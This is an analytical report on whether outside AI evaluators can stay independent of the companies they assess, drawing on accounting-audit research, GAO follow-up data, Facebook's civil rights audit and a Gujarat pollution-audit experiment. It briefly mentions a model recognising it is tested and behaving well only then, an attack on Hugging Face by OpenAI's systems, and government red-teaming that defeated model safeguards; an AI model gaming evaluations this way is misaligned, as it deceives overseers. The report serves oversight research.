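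One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI. Readers therefore lacked a relevant fact, but the omission does not show that the researcher was lenient toward OpenAI. People who have worked at an AI company may also know best where to look for its problems. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than these examples support.

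Defenders of unpaid evaluation can reply that reputation and donor funding discourage evaluators from softening their reports to keep access. A nonprofit evaluator has little to offer except its credibility. If it were caught hiding a serious danger to keep its access, it could lose its donors, its best staff and the trust of the governments that relied on it. In DeAngelo's terms, nearly everything it has is a deposit that it could forfeit by misreporting. Donors who give because they worry about AI may also want tough reports, and they can keep paying the evaluator's staff if a company cuts off its access.

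This objection is serious, and concern for reputation may well keep some evaluators honest. But the risk to an evaluator's reputation depends on the chance of exposure. In the invented example, even a firm with 2 million in other business would report if that chance were above 12%. Accountants who hide a problem can be exposed by bankruptcies, lawsuits and the regulator's inspections. An AI evaluator that softens a conclusion that rests on secret evidence may never face another expert who has seen that evidence. An accident could expose the evaluator, but a real risk can exist for years before it causes one.

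Donors also differ in what they want from an evaluator. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and such donors could lose money from a damaging report. Donors who are very worried about AI might instead reward alarming conclusions. Their funding would make the evaluator less dependent on the company, but it wouldn't make its reports more accurate. An evaluator is probably in the best position with several donors who disagree with one another because, like an accounting firm with many clients, it depends less on any one of them.

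How often companies punish criticism also matters. METR repeatedly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic still gave it more access than ever in October 2026. In the invented example, the client left with probability 0.4. If the figure for AI companies were 0.1, the smaller firm's expected loss from reporting would be only 30,000, and it would do better to report.

One company's treatment of one evaluator is not enough to estimate that probability, though. METR may have limited its criticisms to what it expected Anthropic to accept, and it is well enough known that dropping it would attract attention. A company might drop a less prominent evaluator by simply not replying to its next email. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know which evaluators each company had worked with, what they reported, and whether the company invited them back. Brundage and colleagues observe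 that outsiders rarely see even the terms on which a company grants access.

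## How auditors come to share a client's view

DeAngelo's theory concerns auditors who know about a problem and must decide whether to report it. But auditors can also overlook a problem, without any threat or bribe, because they have come to see the system as the client does.

Suppose an airline asks an auditor to review the failures of its customer-service chatbot. On the first morning, the staff explain that they sort failed conversations into "unclear question", "off topic" and "wrong answer", and that most failures happen because customers write unclear questions. They show the auditor 20 examples, 15 of them with very unclear questions. That afternoon, the auditor reads a conversation in which a customer asked, "Can I still change it if I've checked in?" The chatbot explained how to change seats, but the customer meant the flight. The auditor marks this as an unclear question. After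 a morning with a passenger-rights group, the same auditor might well have marked it as a wrong answer.

The deployer's staff supplied the categories, the first explanation and most of the examples that the auditor used to interpret an ambiguous case. Nobody lied to the auditor, and the staff may be right about most of the failures.

### Bias without corruption

Researchers in psychology and management used this idea to explain the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The energy company Enron had collapsed after overstating its profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. In 1997, Bazerman and other colleagues had argued that auditors could not be impartial while their clients hired and paid them. Moore, Tetlock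 and colleagues developed the argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) and called the process "moral seduction".

The argument starts from experiments showing that people with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and look for flaws in the evidence against it, while sincerely believing that they are being fair. They can do this only if the evidence is somewhat ambiguous, but according to Martin's summary of the 2002 article, very little ambiguity is enough. The article therefore argues that stricter accounting standards probably would not help much.

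Auditors have a stake in pleasing the client's managers, who choose them, pay them and may later offer them jobs. Moore and colleagues add that people easily come to favor members of their own group, and that few things create a common identity as effectively as moving staff between auditor and client. Auditors also usually approve or reject an accounting treatment the client proposes, rather than working out the accounts themselves. In earlier experiments, people were more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

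Small approvals can then lead to larger ones. In Moore and colleagues' example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor ignores it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering it up together. Moore and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment prevents this, because a lawsuit is distant and uncertain, while an auditor who objects may lose income and standing immediately.

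If the argument is right, an auditor's sincere denial of bias is weak evidence. In 2000, a representative of the accounting profession told the US securities regulator, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Industry lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found a single audit tainted by an accounting firm's consulting work for the same client. Moore and colleagues reply that unconscious bias leaves no written evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain no documented case of METR dropping a true finding to please the company, which is only mildly reassuring for the same reason. But a theory of bias that leaves no trace can explain almost any record, so researchers need to test it some other way.

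### Testing the theory on auditors and advisers

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five difficult cases to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor in 21%.

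That amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though the client was imaginary and the auditors did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

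However, the result was barely statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how favorably they valued the items in the accounts. The researchers also asked some auditors to work out the right accounting before judging the company's version. This made no significant difference, so the experiment does not support the premise that auditors are more lenient because they start from someone else's proposal.

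Each of the other two experiments had 112 participants, mostly young adults, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company, and the buyer and seller then used their advisers' reports to negotiate a price for it.

The advisers also wrote a private estimate of the company's value, which only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure. This gave them a reason to be impartial, but their private estimates still favored the side they were advising.

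| What the researchers varied | Sellers' advisers' average | Buyers' advisers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they paid the advisers | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million |
| How well advisers knew their clients | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million |

The advisers knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. When the researchers varied payment, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by an average of $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts add up to only about an eighth of the gap.

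Differences in how advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates, although the researchers had expected larger financial incentives to produce more bias. Some advisers received a fixed $9, some received $3 plus a payment that depended on the sale price, and some received $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards, much as a satisfied company might rehire its auditor. In the third experiment, every adviser received $9, and the amount of contact with clients also made no significant difference. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some first spent a few minutes chatting with them about their hobbies and home towns.

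Two of the researchers' four predictions therefore failed. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and condition, so the experiments could easily have missed an effect of money or friendship. The experiments do suggest that people can become biased just by taking a stranger's side for a short time. An AI evaluator is not supposed to take a side, which might reduce the bias, but may work with the same company for years.

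### Auditors who identify with their clients

Surveys of working auditors show a similar pattern. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 auditors and found that those who identified more strongly with a client were more likely to give in to the client's preferred position. Auditors who had more experience or identified strongly with their profession were less likely to give in. Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, notes that in theory a professional identity helps auditors resist only when it is prominent in their minds.

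Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, obtained similar results from 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms. With Neidermeyer (2017), they also found that auditors were less objective when a client's managers had an inspiring leadership style, and that identification explained only part of this effect. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 Swedish audit partners imagined a negotiation with their largest client. The more they identified with the client, the more they expected to concede or compromise.

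These surveys rely on auditors' self-reports and cannot show causation. An auditor might both identify with a client and agree with it because the client is usually right. Closeness to a client is also not always harmful. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on objectivity. Bamber and Iyer acknowledge that an auditor has to know a client well to do a good audit.

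### Whether the auditor learned something or adopted a frame

An auditor who changes a judgment after talking to a client may have learned something or adopted the client's framing. One way to tell is to ask whether someone with the same information but no relationship to the client would make the same change.

In the airline example, suppose the auditor had classified 100 doubtful conversations before meeting the staff and counted 40 wrong answers. After a week at the airline, the auditor counts 22. A second person, who has never dealt with the airline, also counts 40 at first, then reads everything the staff told the auditor, including logs showing that some customers had selected the wrong menu before typing their question. If the second person's count also falls to about 22, the auditor probably learned something. If it falls only to 32, the new information seems to justify eight of the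 auditor's 18 changes. The other ten may come from the relationship or from ordinary differences between two people's judgment, so it would be better to use several readers.

This test can detect bias in how the auditor read the evidence, but not in the evidence itself. If the airline had withheld its worst conversations, the auditor and the second reader would make the same mistake. The second reader also needs access to the information the auditor used. METR withdrew one criticism after Anthropic privately explained why a model had become less likely to refuse requests, and outsiders cannot repeat that judgment without hearing the explanation.

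Even a second reader who has never met the client might share its assumptions. In AI evaluation it may be hard to find one who doesn't, because companies and evaluators often draw on the same small group of people, who tend to worry about the same risks. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the ways to evaluate it.

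### Personal, financial and intellectual ties in AI evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations, including METR and Transluce, that promotes independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced its members' connections and found that many belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could destroy humanity.

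For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the evaluators that Bak-Coleman discusses, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to the movement. METR's former chief operating officer, now on its board, was a founding advisor to Transluce. Bak-Coleman objects to this structure more than to any person in it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. In a later post, Bak-Coleman added that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI then chose as an embedded assessor.

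METR names its donors, who include foundations, individuals and pooled funds run by Longview. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from people who work at the leading ones. Bak-Coleman does not think routing money through a charity settles the matter, and asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity that set up the companies' environmental evaluators.

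Bak-Coleman judges independence by asking, as METR's own policy does, whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people probably would. But this question is about how independent an evaluator looks. Moore and colleagues complained in 2006 that accountants had spent decades improving the appearance of independence while avoiding reforms that might have produced actual independence. An evaluator could judge fairly despite many awkward ties, or be biased without any. Bak-Coleman's map of connections doesn't show whether they changed anyone's conclusions.

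Some ties between auditors and clients are social. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if the staff who dealt with the company had to meet the legal independence standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

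Embedding auditors in the companies they audit could strengthen their ties to staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays until "the staffers become almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards, also quoted in the article, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

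In September 2026, Axios reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Critics had singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

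These criticisms suggest different errors. An evaluator who likes a company's staff might underestimate the risks of its models, while one who belongs to a movement that fears catastrophe might overestimate some of them. The same evaluator could make both errors, for example by trusting a company's account of its safeguards while paying far more attention to rogue AI than to discrimination. Critics also have assumptions about risk, as when Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim. Bak-Coleman would presumably want evaluators to study other things.

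METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and the Anthropic reports it reviews are also about catastrophes. If both sides already agree that these are the risks that matter, neither is likely to notice what they leave out. This would not be capture as defined here, because the evaluator's view would not have shifted. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that many people choose this work because it seems cooperative and avoids conflict. If so, some evaluators were inclined to get along with companies before working with them.

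### What evaluators can say in reply

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do. Even Chiodo, who worries about the staff drinks, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that an audit team needs someone with expertise matching every role on the development team. Much of that expertise is inside the companies, so excluding everyone with a connection to them might remove some bias but cause audits to miss many more flaws.

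METR has also published disagreements with Anthropic, such as the one over the warning threshold. Evaluators can disagree with a company about whether progress has doubled and still share its belief that this is the question to ask. But METR has directly challenged Anthropic's framing as well, by telling the company it was wrong to concentrate on whether AI could replace researchers entirely. This is decent evidence that METR has not simply adopted Anthropic's view, though it is weak evidence about less prominent evaluators.

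There seems to be no research on AI evaluators comparable to the research on accountants. Nobody has published a comparison of how former company employees and other evaluators grade the same evidence, or a survey of how strongly evaluators identify with the companies they examine. Evaluators also rarely publish what they thought before they met the company, so outsiders can't see which judgments changed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. If companies agreed, researchers could study those differences.

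Researchers could also adapt the experiment on accountants to AI evaluators, by giving them all the same safety report and telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among the accountants, they would need roughly 115 people in each group, but METR's website lists only 25 technical staff. They could use fewer people if each evaluator judged some reports for a developer and others for a regulator, but the evaluators might then guess the purpose of the experiment.

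## What organizations do with findings, and what the next audit looks for

Even an unbiased audit helps the people a system affects only if somebody acts on it. After publication, the deployer decides whether to accept each finding. If it accepts one, it should repair the problem, and someone should test the repair. The auditor can then close the finding by taking it off the list of open problems, or carry it over into the plan for the next audit.

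Suppose an auditor finds that a city's housing chatbot often gives tenants the wrong deadline for appealing an eviction. The city accepts the finding in a letter, and its supplier adds a paragraph about deadlines to the chatbot's instructions. The auditor has to question the chatbot again to know whether tenants now get the right deadline, but might close the finding after reading only the letter or the new paragraph. Some published figures cover only whether recommendations were accepted. For example, the ICO reported that police forces had accepted all 107 of its recommendations on facial recognition, wholly or in part, but that figure doesn't show how many they carried out.

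### How a public auditor keeps count

The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, checks on its recommendations at least once a year and publishes the results. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had carried out 77% of recommendations within five years, slightly below the 80% target. The GAO used to allow four years, and on that measure the rate fell from 77% in 2020 to 70% in 2024, so some or all of the apparent recovery in 2025 may come from the extra year. The GAO disclosed the change and attributed it to government problems becoming more complex and often involving several agencies. When the GAO announced its next annual report in November 2026, it mentioned 1,173 new recommendations but no implementation rate.

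The GAO's figures for a single agency can be more informative. According to its *Director of National Intelligence*, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies had implemented 76 of the 139 recommendations it received between July 2011 and September 2026. Another 57 were still open, and the GAO had closed six for other reasons, such as the end of a program. An AI auditor should also count findings closed for other reasons separately. Companies often replace a model within a year or two, and an auditor could then close every finding about the old model even if nobody had fixed anything and the new model had the same faults.

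Sometimes the GAO also checks what a repair achieved. In 2021, it reported that the Small Business Administration had too few controls against fraud in a pandemic loan program. The agency added automated screening and checked applications against tax records. In July 2025, the GAO found that these controls had saved $16.6 billion by stopping loans to ineligible or fraudulent applicants.

Many recommendations take much longer. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) includes one from January 2008 about the approval of experimental Medicaid programs. Congress did not act on it until July 2025. Agencies can be slow to implement even the recommendations that GAO marks as priorities. The Department of Labor implemented two of its 12 in about a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

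Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, gives several reasons why agencies take so long to act on recommendations. Agencies change leaders, lack the resources to carry out every recommendation, and face some problems that take years to solve. Paul, a retired federal executive who also worked in an inspector general's office, thinks it helps if auditors and agencies talk regularly and discuss draft findings early. But agencies sometimes accept a recommendation on paper with no plan to implement it, so they disagree with their auditors more often than their formal replies suggest.

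Paul also found that clear recommendations are easier to close than vague ones or ones that cover several problems. Writing clear recommendations is good practice, but an auditor could take this too far by recommending only small, easy changes to raise its implementation rate. An auditor with a rate of 95% might therefore do less good than the GAO does with 77%.

### What companies did about 179 serious findings

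No equivalent of the GAO checks on AI companies every year. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched public documents for companies' responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

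Casper and colleagues classified 211 of these findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under AI developers' own public safety frameworks. They had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 met them. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

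A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general promise to take safety seriously would not count, nor would a repair the company never announced. OpenAI's response to the outside reviewers of gpt-oss probably wouldn't count either, because it changed the company's experiments and not the model.

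The 86% therefore doesn't measure how many problems companies ignored. A company might repair a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers or embarrassing itself. It might announce a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator who prompted it, or have already found the same problem itself. It might not have had time to respond to a report from August 2026. If companies had quietly repaired half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record is compatible with companies having dealt with anywhere from 14% to 100% of the problems. Casper and colleagues conclude only that public evidence is limited that companies consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify.

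This is still a serious criticism. A company could usually say it had repaired a weakness without explaining how to exploit it, and outsiders can't retest a repair they don't know about.

The classification can also miss hazards that developers' frameworks omit, because it takes its definition of a safety hazard from those frameworks, which are part of the client's framing. If no framework mentions discrimination in hiring, for example, even a well-documented finding about it would probably not be among the 211, and the study would not show whether the company had responded.

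Governments were not much quicker to act. Casper and colleagues found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Readers also need enough detail to judge whether a response is adequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares short assessment summaries with detailed reports. Evaluators can publish recommendations and the developer's replies in either format, but a detailed report makes it easier to see whether the proposed action would solve the problem. It also takes more work and may reveal weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. An evaluator could reduce that risk by publishing the finding first and the details after a successful retest.

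### Repairs and retests by government institutes

Some of the best-documented repairs followed tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic over several rounds, and the two companies published accounts of the work in September 2025.

The American center tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf, and found two new security weaknesses. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. The British institute had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI made changes in response to some of them, and the institute then tested the strengthened safeguards.

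Both institutes also tested successive versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic repaired several weaknesses and redesigned part of the system to fix one that a small patch could not. Anthropic thought the testers found more complicated problems because they had continuing access and talked regularly with its staff. This consultation was especially useful because the testers learned how the safeguards worked and the engineers quickly learned where those safeguards failed.

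These accounts come mainly from the companies, which had an incentive to describe the work as a success. Neither company published a full list of weaknesses showing which were still open and which repairs the institutes had confirmed. Still, OpenAI described a specific repair and credited the people who had found the problem, a kind of response that Casper and colleagues usually could not find.

The institutes also test what models can do, and a company can give them more than one version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Testing the final candidate matters because a model can change a good deal between the first test and the release. But retesting a model's abilities does not show whether anyone has repaired its safeguards.

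The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a better idea of whether safeguards are improving. The institute's experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but this was taking longer. They needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A list of repaired weaknesses would not show this change, because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain. The effort a skilled attacker needs is also closer to what the public cares about. However, the comparison does not measure the effect of any one repair, because the two models were different.

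Outsiders may find it harder to follow such work in the United States. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to hand over key documents about its newer, voluntary testing arrangement. The government had reached an agreement with a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, after a lawsuit over public records. Without these documents, outsiders can't easily check whether the government requires companies to fix the problems its testers find, or whether anyone tests the fixes.

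### How a deployer learns the test

A deployer that has been through one audit knows a lot about what auditors will look for in the next one. Without cheating, it can then improve its audit results much more than it improves its system.

In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot is supposed to send customers to a pharmacist when they ask about drugs that are dangerous together. An auditor asks it 200 questions, and it fails on 40. The auditor gives the pharmacy all the questions and answers, and engineers add the correct responses to the chatbot's instructions. A year later, the auditor asks the same 200 questions, along with 200 new ones that nobody at the pharmacy has seen, written by the same method.

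| | Questions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Second audit, repeated questions | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Second audit, fresh questions | 200 | 34 | 17% |

If the auditor had used only the repeated questions, it would have reported that failures had fallen by 90%. If customers ask 10,000 questions of this kind a month, the repeated test suggests that the chatbot now fails on about 200 of them, but the fresh test suggests about 1,700, compared with 2,000 a year earlier.

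Even that small improvement might be due to chance. With 200 questions in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell a three-point fall from no change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small, the auditor would need about 2,600 questions in each audit.

The engineers in this example repaired exactly what the auditor had shown them. Other deployers might choose the version of a model that does best on last year's test, or train a model on questions very similar to the auditor's. People also adapt, as factory managers may have done once they knew what a returning auditor cared about. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, as METR feared with Claude, it may behave well even on questions it has never seen.

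Repeating only the 40 questions that the chatbot failed would be worse, because chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. If the chatbot gets each of those questions wrong half the time, it will pass about 20 of them on the second attempt even if nobody has changed anything.

The auditor should still repeat some questions to see whether a particular repair has lasted. Software engineers routinely do this to check that an update has not brought back an old fault. But the auditor should report the results from repeated and fresh questions separately, and use the fresh questions to estimate the risk to customers.

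Questions are no longer fresh once the auditor shares them. It's still better to tell the pharmacy about every serious failure and pay for new questions each time, because if the auditor kept some failures secret to use again, customers would go on getting dangerous answers that it already knew about. The auditor can also explain what the failures have in common, for example that most of them involve brand names, so that engineers can fix the cause instead of 40 separate answers.

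### When old findings fill the agenda

Writing new questions of the same kind does not help an auditor discover a different kind of problem. Discovering one takes time, and follow-up can use up much of the time available.

Suppose an auditor has 60 days for each audit and finds one problem for every three days spent looking for new ones. The first audit produces 20 findings. In the second, the auditor spends a day and a half checking each of those 20, or 30 days in all, and finds ten new problems in the remaining 30 days. If the deployer has repaired half of the old ones, 20 findings are again open at the end. Later audits will go the same way, with half the auditor's time going to old findings even though the deployer keeps making repairs.

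Dropping old findings would be worse in some ways, because a deployer that expected the auditor to forget them could just wait instead of fixing them. An auditor that publishes "still open after three years" puts pressure on a deployer. A better solution is to pay for follow-up separately, so that open findings don't take time from the search for new ones. The deployer could also take on more of the work by supplying evidence of repairs, as long as the auditor tests a sample. A different audit firm would probably ask different questions too, as Federsel found in financial audits.

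Audit plans also go out of date when the technology changes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. An auditor that spent three years checking how a company's models answered such prompts might have an excellent record of getting problems fixed but know very little about what the company's newer AI agents do when they work for hours on their own.

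### Three reports on Facebook

Facebook's civil rights audit ran from 2018 to 2020, produced three public reports, and shows how these problems develop over several rounds. The company agreed to the audit after civil rights groups had long complained about discriminatory advertising, voter suppression and hate speech on the platform. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office in Washington, conducted it with the law firm Relman Colfax.

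Murphy began by asking civil rights groups what worried them, so the questions did not come only from Facebook. The first report, in December 2018, described these concerns and concentrated on voter suppression, because the company had just been through the midterm elections. The second, in June 2019, covered the moderation of posts, advertising, the coming election and census, and how Facebook made decisions that affected civil rights. The last, in July 2020, returned to all of these and added chapters on diversity, privacy and algorithmic bias. In this case, returning to old findings did not keep the auditors from adding new subjects, though they needed a much longer report to cover both.

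Because the reports were public, readers could follow a recommendation from one report to the next. In 2019, Facebook banned praise and support for white nationalism, but the auditors objected that the ban covered only posts that used the term. They recommended extending it to posts that expressed the same ideas without the term. A year later, Facebook had still not done so, and the auditors repeated the recommendation. If they had given this advice privately, the public would not have known that Facebook had already had a year to act on it.

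The final report also shows why an auditor should check how a company applies a new rule before closing a finding. The auditors had welcomed Facebook's stronger policy against false information about voting. In its first major test, in May 2020, Facebook decided that several of President Trump's posts about mail-in ballots did not violate the policy. The auditors thought this reading was far too narrow. They acknowledged real progress elsewhere but warned that "vexing and heartbreaking decisions" had set civil rights back.

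The auditors found that Facebook was developing tools and guidance to help its teams check their models for fairness, and they recommended making these checks mandatory across the company. This recommendation was about process because the audit did not itself measure how Facebook's algorithms treated different groups.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that the company would not make every change the auditors had called for. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, published its own count of 117 recommendations and commitments. It had implemented 65, was still working on 42, was considering eight and had declined two. This is more than most AI companies publish about outside findings, and it is useful to see the refusals. But Meta decided what counted as implemented, and the auditors did not return for a fourth report to check.

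Facebook's housing advertisements show how much such a count can miss. In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to stop advertisers from using age, gender or postal code to choose who saw advertisements for housing, jobs or credit. The auditors tracked this commitment from their second report to their third, and Facebook did change the options it offered advertisers. But *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski et al., 2019), which tested advertisements bought on Facebook, found that the company's own software could still show them to very different audiences by race and gender, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. The US Justice Department sued Meta partly over this in June 2022, and the company agreed the same day to build a new system to reduce the differences in who saw housing advertisements.

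## Rules meant to keep the consultation and protect the findings

Meta could publish its own count of what it had fixed because nobody else had the job of checking. Most proposals for reforming audits would have outsiders do more of the checking, or make them less dependent on the company, while still letting the auditors and the company consult each other. The best evidence that this can succeed comes from polluting factories in western India.

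### The Gujarat experiment

Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and sends the results to the state regulator, which can fine a factory or close it. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

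Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old rules. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

The researchers changed several things at once for the 233 plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Outside technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

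The researchers also re-checked plants under the old rules, and found that false reports were routine. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust that come out of a chimney, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

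Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which would bring the 29% down to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came mainly from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mostly at the dirtiest plants. If pollution were normally distributed, a fall of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits or penalties.

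In the formula for expected findings, the new arrangement mostly raised r, the chance that a finding stays in the report. The auditors could already measure smoke, and they lost little knowledge of context because they still visited the plants and could question the staff freely. But each plant in the new arrangement got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks or the bonus.

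### What could carry over to AI

Payment from a common pool would be the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund for outside assessments, because donations are unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by convening its founding members. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, whereas the plants in Gujarat had no say in which auditors the pool paid. An AI fund would need the same separation, for example through a board on which the contributing companies have no vote.

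A fund would do less for evaluators that already take no fee, because they stand to lose access rather than income. To protect them, companies would have to promise access to whichever evaluator the fund sends.

Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified evaluators. Suppose five groups can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and two of them have recently worked for the company being audited. Excluding those two leaves three in the draw, and if the company may reject one, it has considerable influence over the result. A draw among all AI evaluators would be worse, because it might assign a biology test to specialists in model deception.

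A new evaluator each year would also have to learn how the company works from scratch. A compromise would be to draw an evaluator from the right specialty for a single fixed term, perhaps three years, that the company could neither end early nor renew. The evaluator would have time to learn the systems but no next contract to protect. In DeAngelo's terms, the company would no longer control any of the evaluator's future income.

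Re-checks may be the most useful part, and they don't require many evaluators. If the first team has softened five results and a second team repeats a random fifth of all the results, the chance of catching at least one softened result is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). But the second team would need access to the same version of the model, which companies often replace within months, so somebody would have to preserve it.

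AI evaluations are also less standardized than smoke measurements. In Gujarat, the law set a limit, and two technicians with the same instrument should have got similar readings. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive without either softening their findings. The experiment also did not test what happens when the company helps choose the questions, since every auditor had to measure the same pollutants. A central pool would not widen the scope of AI audits unless somebody other than the company also decided what they cover.

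### AEF-1 and the open letter

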